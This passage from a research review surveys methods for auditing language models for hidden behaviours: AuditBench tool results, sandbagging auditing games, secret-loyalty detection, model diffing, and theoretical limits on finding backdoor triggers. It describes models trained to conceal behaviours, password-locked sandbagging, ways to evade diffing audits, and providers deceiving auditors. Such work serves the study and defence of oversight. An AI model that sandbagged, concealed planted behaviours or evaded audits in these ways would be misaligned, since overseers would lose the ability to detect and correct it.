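On these estimates, replacing SFT with KTO made little difference for document-trained models but reduced success on conversation-trained models by more than a third. The best tool, scaffolded text completion, showed a similar pattern. On document-trained models, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs with SFT and 82.6% with KTO. Its overall average of 58.0% implies a success rate of only about 31% on conversation-trained models, where Sheshadri and colleagues report that the gains from scaffolding largely disappeared under KTO.

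A likely explanation is that the training against disclosure took place entirely in chat, so it worked mainly there for both sets of models. The document-trained models had also learned to produce text describing PRISM-4, and nothing in the second stage penalized them for continuing such text outside a chat. The conversation-trained models had no such documents to reproduce.

White-box tools seem to have lost more than plain chat did. With SFT, the five tools raised the average success rate on document-trained models from 40.2% to 46.9% and made almost no difference on conversation-trained models. With KTO, they did worse than plain chat by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones. Combining these numbers with the overall average for plain chat gives the following approximate rates across both training methods:

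| Access | With SFT | With KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 37% | 34% |
| Average of five white-box tools | 40% | 30% |

This is surprising, because the KTO training penalized only the model's replies, not its activations. Under the *AuditBench* post, one commenter said the result meaningfully lowered their confidence in using interpretability tools for audits. Another agreed but thought it counted mainly against the current tools, since researchers have explored only a small part of what white-box access allows.

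The researchers chose settings such as steering strength using 12 of the 56 models, all trained with SFT, so some of the loss may come from the tools fitting SFT models better. The forum post *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* reports an informal test of a different tool, which turns activations into text. Under KTO, that tool's score for strong evidence fell from 0.177 to 0.082 and its score on a second measure fell to zero, which suggests that tuning does not explain all of the loss.

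### From success rates to a number of runs

The formula for random testing also converts a success rate for one model into a required number of runs, if each full run of the agent counts as one test and the runs are independent.

One model learned from documents to argue against AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and then had SFT. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many of these features have a meaning that people can label. The features active in this model included AI governance and criticism of government systems, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until it found that the model's scepticism applied only to AI.

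The agent did even better with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It succeeded in 14 runs with them. Two of the scaffolded tools led to 15 successes each.

| Tool | Successes in 16 runs | Runs for 95% detection | Range consistent with the 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 1 | 47 | 9 to about 1,900 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 8 | 5 | 3 to 11 |
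| Activation oracles | 14 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Scaffolded prefilling or text completion | 15 | 2 | 1 to 3 |

The last column uses a 95% confidence interval for the success rate. One success in 16 runs is too little data to estimate precisely how many runs plain chat would need, but its range still doesn't overlap with those of the tools that succeeded 14 or 15 times. Sheshadri and colleagues also used this behaviour as one of six for developing their tools, so the tools may be less effective on behaviours outside that set.

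The scaffolded tools use more queries per run, so comparing runs overstates how many queries they save. If a plain chat run sends 20 messages, 47 runs send 940, while two scaffolded runs with one large batch each send 200 in total, plus any follow-up questions. The saving would be less than fivefold in queries, compared with more than twentyfold in runs.

More runs also produce more wrong guesses. After 47 runs with plain chat, the overseer would have up to 470 guesses, and only about three of the runs would include the right one. Two scaffolded runs would produce at most 20 guesses. Outside a benchmark, no classifier can check guesses against a known answer, so the overseer has to test them.

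An earlier Anthropic project, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), shows that pooling runs is harder than the formula suggests. Its agent found a model's hidden goal in 13% of runs and often fixated on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent runs at 13% would have a 43% chance of including at least one correct answer. If many more than four were run, either the combined process must often have missed a correct answer that one of the agents had found, or the agents must have tended to miss the same things.

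### Why an average success rate gives the wrong budget

Applied to the 35.5% average for plain chat, the formula gives seven runs for 95% detection. That number is too low, because the average mixes models that the agent nearly always solves with models that it almost never does. If the success rates on individual models are q₁, q₂ and so on, with average q̄, then for m independent runs

average of (1 − qᵢ)^m ≥ (1 − q̄)^m,

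with equality for m above 1 only if all the rates are the same. In the extreme case, the agent always succeeds on 35.5% of the models and never on the others. Seven runs, or 7,000, would then still solve only 35.5% of them.

Two of the behaviours show how misleading an average can be. With plain chat, the agent identified the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and the habit of deferring to users who are wrong in 17 of 64. With summaries from Petri, a program that puts a model through ready-made test scenarios, the numbers were 37 and 41. The totals are almost identical, at 77 and 78 successes in 128 runs, and either average would suggest a budget of four runs. But reaching 95% on the harder of the two behaviours takes ten runs with plain chat and only four with Petri. (Even these counts combine four models per behaviour, so the hardest of the four could need more.)

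An overseer who doesn't know which behaviour to expect has a reason to divide the runs among several tools, because repeating the tool with the best average success rate helps little if its success rate on the model being audited is close to zero.

### Evidence that the agent fails to use

A tool can produce good evidence without improving the audit, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". They noticed it by testing the tools without the agent, using a classifier to judge whether the outputs contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but gave the agent little or no help. A run's chance of success depends on the tool producing evidence and on the agent using it to guess the behaviour correctly, and the agent often failed at the second step.

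In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never used the tool. Scaffolded text completion reliably revealed certain behaviours in document-trained models, but the agent found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs with the unscaffolded version, which gave it the same underlying access. Much of the advantage of scaffolding probably comes from sending many varied prompts without relying on the agent to think of them.

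Other tools misled the agent. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with plain chat. In half of these runs, it used its questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which was not among the 14 behaviours. Steering the target towards honesty, by adding a fixed direction to its activations, often made it admit to faults it did not have. Average success with this tool was 22.3%, well below plain chat.

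The agent also misread evidence it already had. One model, when given an impossible programming problem, writes fake solutions that pass only the specific tests. Its sparse-autoencoder features included the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent took it for flattery.

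The error in the KTO data left evidence that went unnoticed at first. In 11.2% of the KTO training pairs, the preferred reply was a user message instead of an assistant message, so the models sometimes finished a reply and then invented the user's answer to it. Sheshadri and colleagues found this only when they had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours they had not planted. It appeared in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all from KTO models. At that rate, 14 transcripts chosen at random have a 95% chance of including a case, but the agent missed the behaviour because it was looking for something else. After the researchers corrected the data, the rate on a targeted test of the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

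### What the training against disclosure left alone

KTO discouraged the models from talking about their behaviour, but the 1,000 demonstrations trained them to keep showing it, so roughly the same conditions still bring it out. A tester who never asks about flattery can still notice that every reply is flattering. This training against disclosure is much milder than the training in *Sleeper Agents*, which removed the near misses that could have led a tester to the trigger. AuditBench measures how much harder a behaviour is to find when models stop admitting to it. Developers who trained against every visible sign of the behaviour could make it far harder to find.

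AuditBench also trained its models against disclosure in only one round. The admissions used in that round came from Claude Sonnet playing a part, and nobody then checked which prompts still worked on the finished Llama models and trained against those. Nobody trained the models against the scaffolded tools either. Doing so might have lowered the 82.6% success rate of scaffolded text completion on document-trained KTO models.

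Plain chat succeeds often partly because the scoring is generous. A commenter on the *AuditBench* post who had spoken with its authors gave three reasons for the high success rate: ten guesses make the task fairly easy, the training against disclosure works on many of the behaviours but not at all on others, and it is hard to hide a behaviour from unfamiliar prompts.

Sheshadri and colleagues used a single base model for their main results and expect the gap between tools and agents to narrow as agents improve. They also warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely. Each AuditBench model was trained briefly and separately on one behaviour, and such narrow training tends to change a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. A behaviour that developed gradually over ordinary training might not produce such a small, readable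 change, and there might be no documents describing it for the model to repeat.

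## Audits with and without access to weights and training data

The AuditBench agent often succeeded just by sending varied prompts, because the hidden behaviours still showed in the answers. When they don't show, an auditor needs another basis for a good guess about what is hidden, such as the weights, the training data, an earlier version of the model, or knowledge of what someone might want to hide. Several research groups have tested how much these sources help, some of them in blind audits, where the auditors don't know what the model's makers hid.

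### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran one of these audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's replies during training. A reward model is biased if it gives high scores to something that doesn't make a reply better. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), auditors had 52 biases to uncover, and some failed even after tens of researcher-hours.

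The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. Between them, the successful teams searched the training data, examined activations with sparse autoencoders and used prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that direct questions in this study had a success rate of 0% under realistic conditions.

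The audit can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data, because each team had both or neither. Only one team lacked access, and if one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as a bad early hypothesis, there was a 25% chance that it would be this one. The training data was also unusually helpful because it included documents describing the biases, which the researchers had used to teach the model about them. A team that found these documents could read much of the answer there.

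### Five models, two of them underperforming on purpose

A model is "sandbagging" if it hides how capable it is, for example by giving wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect this. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability unless the input contained a password. A blue team of three or four people had to decide which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks.

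One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that the red team trained to answer like the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The other, Oak, underperformed only on cybersecurity challenges. The red team also gave two of the three harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract false suspicion.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. It could not train the models or use gradients. The second phase added 80 person-hours and allowed training. A classification counted as correct if the team gave a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or a harmless model at most 50%.

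| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability after phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one kind of task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. A coin toss for each model would get two or three right on average. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities because of the scoring rule, but the team's written conclusion that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar" was also wrong.

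More queries would not have solved the problem. Cedar's hidden pathway changes the output on most ordinary test questions, so the blue team often saw its effects, but a deliberate mistake looked the same as a weaker model's ordinary mistake. Only the password would have revealed the difference, and it was a string of special tokens that doesn't occur in ordinary text. Query budgets for random testing are based on the assumption that the overseer can recognise a failure, which the blue team could not do here.

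The team relied mainly on changing the prompt and looking for unexpected improvements. However, some harmless models improved more than Cedar did, even with irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses. Yew was a copy of the auditors' small trusted reference model, padded with layers that do nothing. The auditors still found it suspicious because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

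The probes gave better evidence. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the double negatives also set off the probes on Baobab and Oak, and the team did not trust the method enough to rely on it.

Training was the most effective method. The blue team fine-tuned a model on a single correct solution to a task and checked how much its score rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply on many tasks. The team ran out of time before trying this on Oak with the cybersecurity challenges, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points. Training Oak on other tasks revealed nothing, so the auditors still had to guess the right task. The method also raised some harmless models' scores, including Baobab's by 10 points on a set of science questions.

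The comparison between black-box and white-box methods was not quite even. The rules allowed the red team to train its models against the kinds of black-box test it expected, but not against white-box detectors. The probes may have done better partly because nobody had trained the models to evade them.

An easier trial game suggests how much the red team's efforts mattered. The red team made only a token effort, and the harmless models had no misleading behaviors. With 40 person-hours and only transcripts and prompts, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms.

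### What the auditor already knows

An auditor may also have information about the hidden behaviour itself. Lamerton and Roger measured how much this helps auditors detect a "secret loyalty", where a model covertly favours a particular politician under certain conditions. They gave auditors five levels of knowledge and tried five black-box techniques: direct questions, text completion, user sampling and two forms of prefilling. The table shows detection rates for three models of different sizes, with 30 outputs for each combination of model, technique and knowledge level.

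| Level | What the auditor knew | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician it favours | 0% to 17% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the politician | Not comparable |

At each of the first three levels, none of the 450 outputs revealed the loyalty. This is stronger evidence than a single result of zero in 30, after which the true rate could still be about 10%. At level 4, the highest rate was 17%, for direct questions to the middle-sized model. At that rate, an auditor would need 17 outputs for a 95% chance of at least one detection. Text completion and user sampling also revealed the loyalty in two of the three models, in 3% to 13% of outputs. Neither form of prefilling revealed it in any model, so knowing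 the politician's name did not help with every technique.

Surprisingly, knowing the activation condition did not help at all. One possible reason is that an auditor who knows the name can put it straight into a question, while one who knows only the condition still has to guess whom the model favours.

At level 5 the auditor already knows the behaviour and only has to check for it. An automated auditor brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three models. However, the smallest model gave similar-looking replies in 70% of conversations before it had any secret loyalty. Even an auditor who knows what to look for may therefore need an unaltered model for comparison.

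### Comparing two near-identical models

In differential auditing, the auditor receives two models that behave almost identically and has to find out which one has a hidden behaviour and what that behaviour is. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) organised six rounds of these audits, two with image classifiers and four with language models.

In the first round, one classifier in each pair had learned to label any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. The trigger worked about 90% of the time, and the two models' accuracy on ordinary pictures differed by only 0.4% on average. Auditors who added random noise to the pictures identified the altered model in 58% of cases, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Comparing the models' internal features gave the right answer for 9 of 15 pairs, and comparing the pixels that influenced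 each model gave the right answer for 11 of 15. Guessing would get 11 or more right about 6% of the time, so even the better of these two results could be luck.

The most successful method used gradients to change each picture slightly in the direction that most increased a model's error, then compared the two models' errors. It identified the altered model 82% of the time, and 100% of the time when a hint led the auditors to look only at trucks, but it never recovered the red triangle. Identifying the altered model is enough for an overseer who can discard it and use the other one, but not for someone who needs to know what an attacker could do with it.

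The same gap appeared with language models. In one round, the altered model had learned to claim that incurable diseases could be cured. The auditors immediately noticed that one model contained extra components of a kind developers often add during fine-tuning. This pointed to the altered model without any queries but didn't reveal what the model had learned. After a hint to ask for stories about people with cancer, they noticed that this model's stories tended to end more happily. Balappanawar and colleagues still counted the round as a failure because the auditors did not work out the hidden behaviour.

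In another round, the altered model promoted the detergent brand Tide. Prompts based on hints led it to invent companies with Tide-themed names, while several analyses of its internal workings found nothing useful. The only round that was easy without hints used a hidden system message (text that the model receives before each conversation). Prompts alone got the model to reveal these instructions, in one case completely. The conference version of the study, *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, concludes that effective audits of language models need some hint about the behaviour.

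### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The difference between two models can sometimes provide that hint. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had taught them things like false facts about baking, bad medical advice or a preference for cats.

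The researchers ran each pair of models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions j, they calculated the average difference in activations at the middle layer,

δ_j = average of (h_j^fine-tuned − h_j^original),

where h_j is the activation vector at position j. They then translated δ_j into words that a person could read. They also added a multiple of it to the model's activations and let the model write, which exaggerated whatever the fine-tuning had changed. When they did this with the model that had learned to love cats and asked for a joke about a barista, it replied with "cozy cat coffee".

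To test whether these clues help an audit, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts, each of which went to both models. Another language model graded the agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required roughly the right topic, and a grade of 4 or more required specific details.

| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
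|---|---|---|---|
| Clues from activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Clues from activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did better when it had the clues but sent no prompts than when it sent 50 prompts without the clues. The black-box agent could also query the original model, so the advantage came from comparing the models' activations, not just from having a clean version.

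These traces are signs of narrow training, whether or not the model conceals anything. Minder and colleagues think they arise because every fine-tuning example involves the same subject, so it is simpler for the model to represent that subject all the time. When they removed the difference from the activations, all three models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting unrelated text.

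Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026) looked for planted backdoors by comparing models with their clean originals. Their best method turned the change in the weights into a ranked list of tokens. In 11 of 12 settings, a token naming the backdoor's behaviour ranked in the top ten. But this score depends on knowing the right word in advance, whereas an auditor would have to pick it out of the list without knowing it.

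They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One method that searched the weights for the trigger ranked it just as high in a control model as in the backdoored one. The method had detected that the trigger appeared in the fine-tuning data, but an auditor would still have to check whether the trigger affects the model's behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* likewise argues that earlier comparisons with a base model fail to isolate the unusual behaviours that auditors want to find. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that someone who knows how an auditor will compare the models can evade the comparison, and none of their methods withstood every kind of evasion.

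### Signs of concealment in ordinary answers

An auditor without an earlier version of the model could look for signs that it is concealing something. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tested whether a model that hides knowledge of one topic writes differently about other topics. They made models feign ignorance of athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy, then asked them for short stories on unrelated themes. A small language model learned to classify each story as written by an honest model or a concealing one.

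The researchers made the model hide the topic either by retraining it or by leaving its weights alone and adding an instruction to the prompt. With models of about 8 to 12 billion parameters, the classifier was right about 98% of the time when the model was retrained and 63% when it was only prompted. Ten computer science students who judged the stories were right 70% and 64% of the time, respectively, though they often disagreed about individual stories.

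On retrained models, the classifier's accuracy stayed above 95% even for models and topics it had not seen. For concealment by prompt, it failed in most of these cases. It also did worse on larger models. With Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, it gave every story the same label, even after training on stories from the model it was judging. Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, concealment by prompt became harder to detect as model size increased, while concealment by training remained easy to detect at every size.

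An auditor can collect many stories and take a majority vote of the classifier's labels. If the classifier is right 63% of the time and its errors are independent, about 40 stories give a 95% chance of the right verdict. But 63% is an average over different models and topics. If the classifier labels every story from a particular model the same way, more stories will not help.

The fading signs are mainly a problem for auditors who can't see or control the whole prompt, because an auditor with the weights can run the model without the hidden instruction. Concealment by training is closer to the hidden pathways in the other cases, and the results for it look more encouraging. However, Ashok and colleagues attribute its detectability to damage from the training, which made the models less fluent and more repetitive. These models' stories averaged 228 different three-word sequences, compared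 with 314 for concealment by prompt. A more careful method might avoid this damage. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained Cedar to imitate a real, weaker model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts.

A model's activations may contain information that is missing from its answers. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports a test on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to conceal answers. A method that read the activations recovered the concealed answer 82% of the time, compared with 30% for a method that used only the text. It was harder to distinguish cases where the model concealed the answer from cases where it lacked the answer. Given one case of each kind, the detector that used the model's internals scored the concealed answer higher 72% of the time, compared with 65% for a detector that combined several black-box signals. The black-box signals became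 less useful as the model gave its false answers more confidently.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) notes that probes have matched or beaten black-box monitors on many tasks, but the white-box tools in AuditBench did not improve the agent's audits.

### Is planted concealment easier to find?

These results suggest that a deliberately hidden pathway could be easier to find than one left by ordinary training, because someone has to change the model to plant it and an auditor can look for that change. Nobody made such a change to the classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on. It may have used grass since it first learned to recognise cows, so there would be no earlier version that recognised them correctly. Comparing it with its untrained starting point would show everything it had learned, without distinguishing the shortcut from the rest.

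The argument depends on the auditor having a clean earlier version. Taylor and colleagues did not let the blue team identify the models the red team had started from, because it could then have compared their scores with those of the red team's versions. Llama 3.3 70B would have outscored Cedar on many tasks, which would have been a reason to investigate, although a lower score can also mean that a model has really lost an ability. Developers can usually make this comparison, but outside auditors with only black-box access often can't.

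How easily an audit finds a planted behaviour also depends on how narrow the fine-tuning was. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot. When they mixed the narrow training data with an equal amount of unrelated text, their agent no longer averaged a grade above 2 in any setting they tested. The mixing sometimes made the model learn the false facts less well, so an attacker who uses it may have to accept a less reliable behaviour. Tests on narrowly trained models, including those in AuditBench, probably overstate how easy planted behaviours are to find.

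If concealment builds up throughout training, an auditor has no clean version of the model to compare against. When developers repeatedly test a model and train away the failures they find, each saved version has already been through some of this process. Comparing two versions shows what changed between them but may miss a failure that survived in both.

An unrelated model can serve as a reference when no clean version exists. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a way to find internal features that one model has and a differently built model lacks. It presents the method as a first step towards finding unexpected behaviour, which other tests must confirm. The method is unlikely to reveal a shortcut that both models learned. Shared shortcuts are a real possibility when the opacity is incidental, since Tao and colleagues found that natural triggers often work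 on several models trained on the same data.

The training data may be a better guide to shortcuts than another model. If only ten of 10,000 cow pictures in the data show a cow away from grass, an auditor can discover this without querying the classifier, then test for a shortcut with a few pictures of cows on beaches. The weights can also suggest what to test, as they did for glitch tokens. An auditor with the training data but no earlier version of the model might find an incidental shortcut more easily than a backdoor that an attacker had spread thinly through millions of ordinary-looking examples.

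## When targeted queries cannot beat random ones

Every successful targeted search described so far relied on a clue, such as a short embedding, a near miss or a difference between two versions of a model. Without a clue, a targeted query is no more likely to hit a trigger than a random one. Srivastava proves this in a preprint dated 20 February 2026 by constructing trigger sets so scattered that earlier answers don't help a tester choose the next query.

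### Scattered triggers

The construction assigns every possible input a secret number between 0 and 1. An input is a trigger if its number is below ε, and the model behaves safely on all the others. A model could not store a separate random number for every input, so Srivastava computes the numbers from a polynomial with m secret random coefficients,

h(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + a_(m−1)x^(m−1),

where the arithmetic wraps around at a large number and the result is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. One point on a line with random slope and intercept gives no information about the line's height anywhere else, although two points fix the whole line. In the same way, m − 1 values of this polynomial give no information about its value at a new input. A tester with a budget of m queries therefore cannot exploit the formula.

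A tester who chooses each query based on earlier answers has at most an mε chance of hitting a trigger in m queries. Whatever answers the tester has seen, the next new input has probability ε of being a trigger, so the expected number of hits is mε. The probability of at least one hit cannot exceed the expected number of hits. With ε = 0.001, 100 queries have at most a 10% chance of hitting a trigger, however they are chosen.

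This bound becomes useless at 1,000 queries, where mε reaches 1. The first step implies that the sharper formula for random testing also applies to adaptive testing here, although Srivastava states that it doesn't. If every new query misses with probability 1 − ε after any run of misses, then m different queries all miss with probability (1 − ε)^m. An adaptive tester therefore needs 2,995 queries for a 95% chance of a hit, the same number as a random tester.

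### Rare in tests but common in use

Srivastava also proves a lower limit on how accurately an adaptive tester can estimate the model's risk in use. In the worst case, the average error is at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε),

where L is again the difference in average loss between trigger and ordinary inputs. (The proof needs users' inputs to be spread over far more possibilities than the tester can try, or the tester could simply check them all.) The corresponding limit for random testing has δ, the trigger rate in actual use, in place of the first ε. This makes a large difference. With ε = 0.001, L = 1 and 100 queries, the adaptive limit is about 0.0002, while the limit for the driver in the snow was nearly a quarter.

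The adaptive limit is so low because scattering affects users as well as testers. Each input a user submits has probability ε of being a trigger, so triggers make up a share ε of any input distribution fixed in advance, averaged over the secret coefficients. If testers hit scattered triggers once in 1,000 queries, users can expect to hit them about as often.

Triggers can be rare in tests and common in use only if users' inputs concentrate on them. An ordinary shift in inputs can cause this, as it did for the driver in the snow. But the triggers then share a feature, and a tester who thinks of it can find them in a few queries. If the triggers share no such feature, only someone with private information about which inputs are triggers can concentrate users' inputs on them.

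### Triggers that only a key holder can find

Srivastava's cryptographic theorem describes someone with this private information. Each input has two n-bit parts, x and π, and is a trigger if f(π) = x, where the function f depends on a secret key. A tester who chooses both parts at random hits a trigger with probability 2^-n. Someone who can reverse f can compute a matching π for any x, so every input in use can be a trigger. Here ε is almost zero and δ is 1.

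The theorem assumes that f is a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. It also assumes that the tester cannot compute f. Srivastava concludes that no efficient tester without the trapdoor can distinguish the unsafe model from a safe one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

The proof in the February version has a gap. One-wayness means that if someone picks a random π and reveals only f(π), nobody can feasibly find an input that gives the same value. The tester has an easier task, because they choose both parts of the query and need only one matching pair. RSA, the best-known candidate for a trapdoor one-way function, raises its input to a power and takes the remainder after dividing by a large number. With any key, an input of 1 gives an output of 1. A tester who submits 1 for both parts will activate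 a trigger on the first query, without reversing the function.

The argument depends on a stronger assumption, unpredictability: nobody without the key can produce any matching pair except by luck. A keyed function whose outputs look random to everyone else has this property. With n = 128, a billion queries would then have about a 3 in 10^30 chance of hitting a trigger. The result would still apply only to black-box access, because the model needs the key to check for a match, and an overseer with the weights might be able to extract it.

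Srivastava's last theorem covers white-box access. Suppose a probe reads the switch from the model's activations, correctly flagging a share α₁ of triggers and correctly clearing a share α₀ of other inputs. Let γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. To estimate the risk in use to within r, with a chance of failure of at most η, the theorem requires

(18/(γ²r²)) ln(12/η)

inputs from the tests and the same number from actual use. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, with r and η both 0.05, this comes to about 62,000 of each.

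An overseer who has inputs from actual use, and can score the model's answers to them, doesn't need a probe. By a standard bound, averaging the losses on about 740 of those inputs gives the same accuracy. So the absence of the trigger rate ε from this formula doesn't show that the probe gets around the problem of rare triggers. The theorem is better evidence for the value of knowing what users submit than for the value of reading the weights.

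### Changing the model after the audit

In all these results the model stays the same during the search. A company under audit could instead answer honestly and change its model afterwards. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, studied this problem for a measure called demographic parity, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

μ = Pr(approved | group 1) − Pr(approved | group 0).

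One of their examples shows how random testing can fail. Suppose a lender rejects everyone in group 0 and has 800 possible applicants in group 1. An auditor who checks 400 of them at random can estimate the approval rate to within about five percentage points. The lender can then change its decisions on the other 400 and move the rate by up to 50 percentage points. Repeating the same queries would not expose the change, because none of them cover the altered decisions.

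Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if this kind of switch can't make its estimate wrong by more than a tolerance τ. The company may switch to any model in a known class that gives the same answers to the audit's queries, so every such model's μ must be within τ of the estimate.

Knowing the class of models can make targeted queries far more efficient. Suppose a lender ranks 1,000 applicants by income and approves everyone above some cut-off. An auditor who knows this can find the cut-off in about ten queries by halving the range each time, and the cut-off fixes the decision for every applicant. Ten random queries would typically leave about 180 applicants whose decisions the lender could still change.

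For a general class, Yan and Zhang treat the audit as a game in which the auditor picks the most useful query and an opponent gives the least helpful answer. Let V be the set of models that fit all the answers so far. The number of further queries needed is

Cost(V) = 0 if the values of μ in V differ by at most 2τ, and otherwise

Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V after answer y to query x).

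An auditor who follows this rule never needs more than Cost(H) queries, where H is the whole class, and no deterministic strategy can guarantee success with fewer. Up to a constant factor, Cost(H) is at most (1/τ²) ln|H|, where |H| is the number of models in the class. This bound is helpful when the class is small, but if the class contains every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers to N inputs, ln|H| is about 0.69N and the bound is larger than N.

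### When any pattern of answers is possible

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that no active strategy beats random sampling in this last case. Their theorem requires a finite set of inputs, yes-or-no answers and an auditor who knows which group each input belongs to. The company must keep the answers it has already given but can switch to any pattern of answers on the remaining inputs. The largest possible difference in μ between two models that fit the audit is then

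2 − (share of group 1 queried + share of group 0 queried).

This number depends on how the queries are split between the groups, not on the company's answers or which inputs are chosen within a group. With 300 inputs in one group, 700 in the other, and 100 queries available, querying 30 from the first and 70 from the second leaves a possible difference of 1.8, while using all 100 on the smaller group leaves about 1.67. To match an active strategy, a random one must therefore sample the same share of each group as the active one does. Even the best split doesn't make such an audit practical, because reducing the difference to 0.1 by sampling both groups equally means querying 95% of all inputs.

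An auditor who does not know what class of model the company uses is in the same position, because they cannot rule out any pattern of answers. Godinot and colleagues extend the argument to models that can fit any answers to the audit's queries while staying accurate elsewhere. For these models, they prove a lower limit on the possible difference, which again depends on the shares queried and not on which inputs the auditor picks. The limit applies to every strategy, but they do not prove that random sampling reaches it, so targeted and random queries tie exactly only under the stronger assumption that any pattern of answers is possible.

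Targeted queries can still beat random ones on simpler models. In one simulation, a toy model could store answers for some of 1,000 inputs and answered no to the rest. With 100 queries, the best possible audit beat a random one only when the model could store answers for less than about 70% of the inputs. Godinot and colleagues also ran random audits of 10% of the inputs in three real datasets. The most flexible models left a possible difference of almost 2 on two of them. Linear models left a very small possible difference on the larger datasets.

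Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, give a more general account of when targeting helps. Their bounds depend on a "star number", which measures how many comparisons between groups a class of models can alter one at a time without changing the others. When this number is large, their lower bound on the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/τ. Searching for a hidden trigger is similar, because a model may differ from a safe one in a single place, and queries anywhere else would not reveal the difference.

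### Changing the answers during the audit

A provider that recognises an auditor's queries can also answer them falsely. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's public ad library. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts. It then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the adverts they turned up, instead of checking advertisers systematically.

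Very few false answers can be enough to pass a fairness audit. If a model's gap between two groups is d and the permitted gap is τ, the provider needs to change at least

(d − τ) · n_min

answers, where n_min is the number of queries from the smaller group. Suppose that the audit has 200 queries from each group, the gap is 0.26 and the limit is 0.25. Changing two answers is then enough.

The 2026 paper proposes an "oblivious" audit, in which the provider doesn't learn which answers the auditor reads. The provider and auditor agree on a large set of candidate inputs, and the provider commits to an answer for each one. The auditor then picks a random subset and reads those answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching entries from a database without revealing which ones. A provider that wants to cheat must alter answers across the whole candidate set.

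Let N_min be the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. Godinot and colleagues prove that the provider can pass with probability at least 1 − β by changing

(d − τ + √(2 ln(4/β)/n_min)) · N_min

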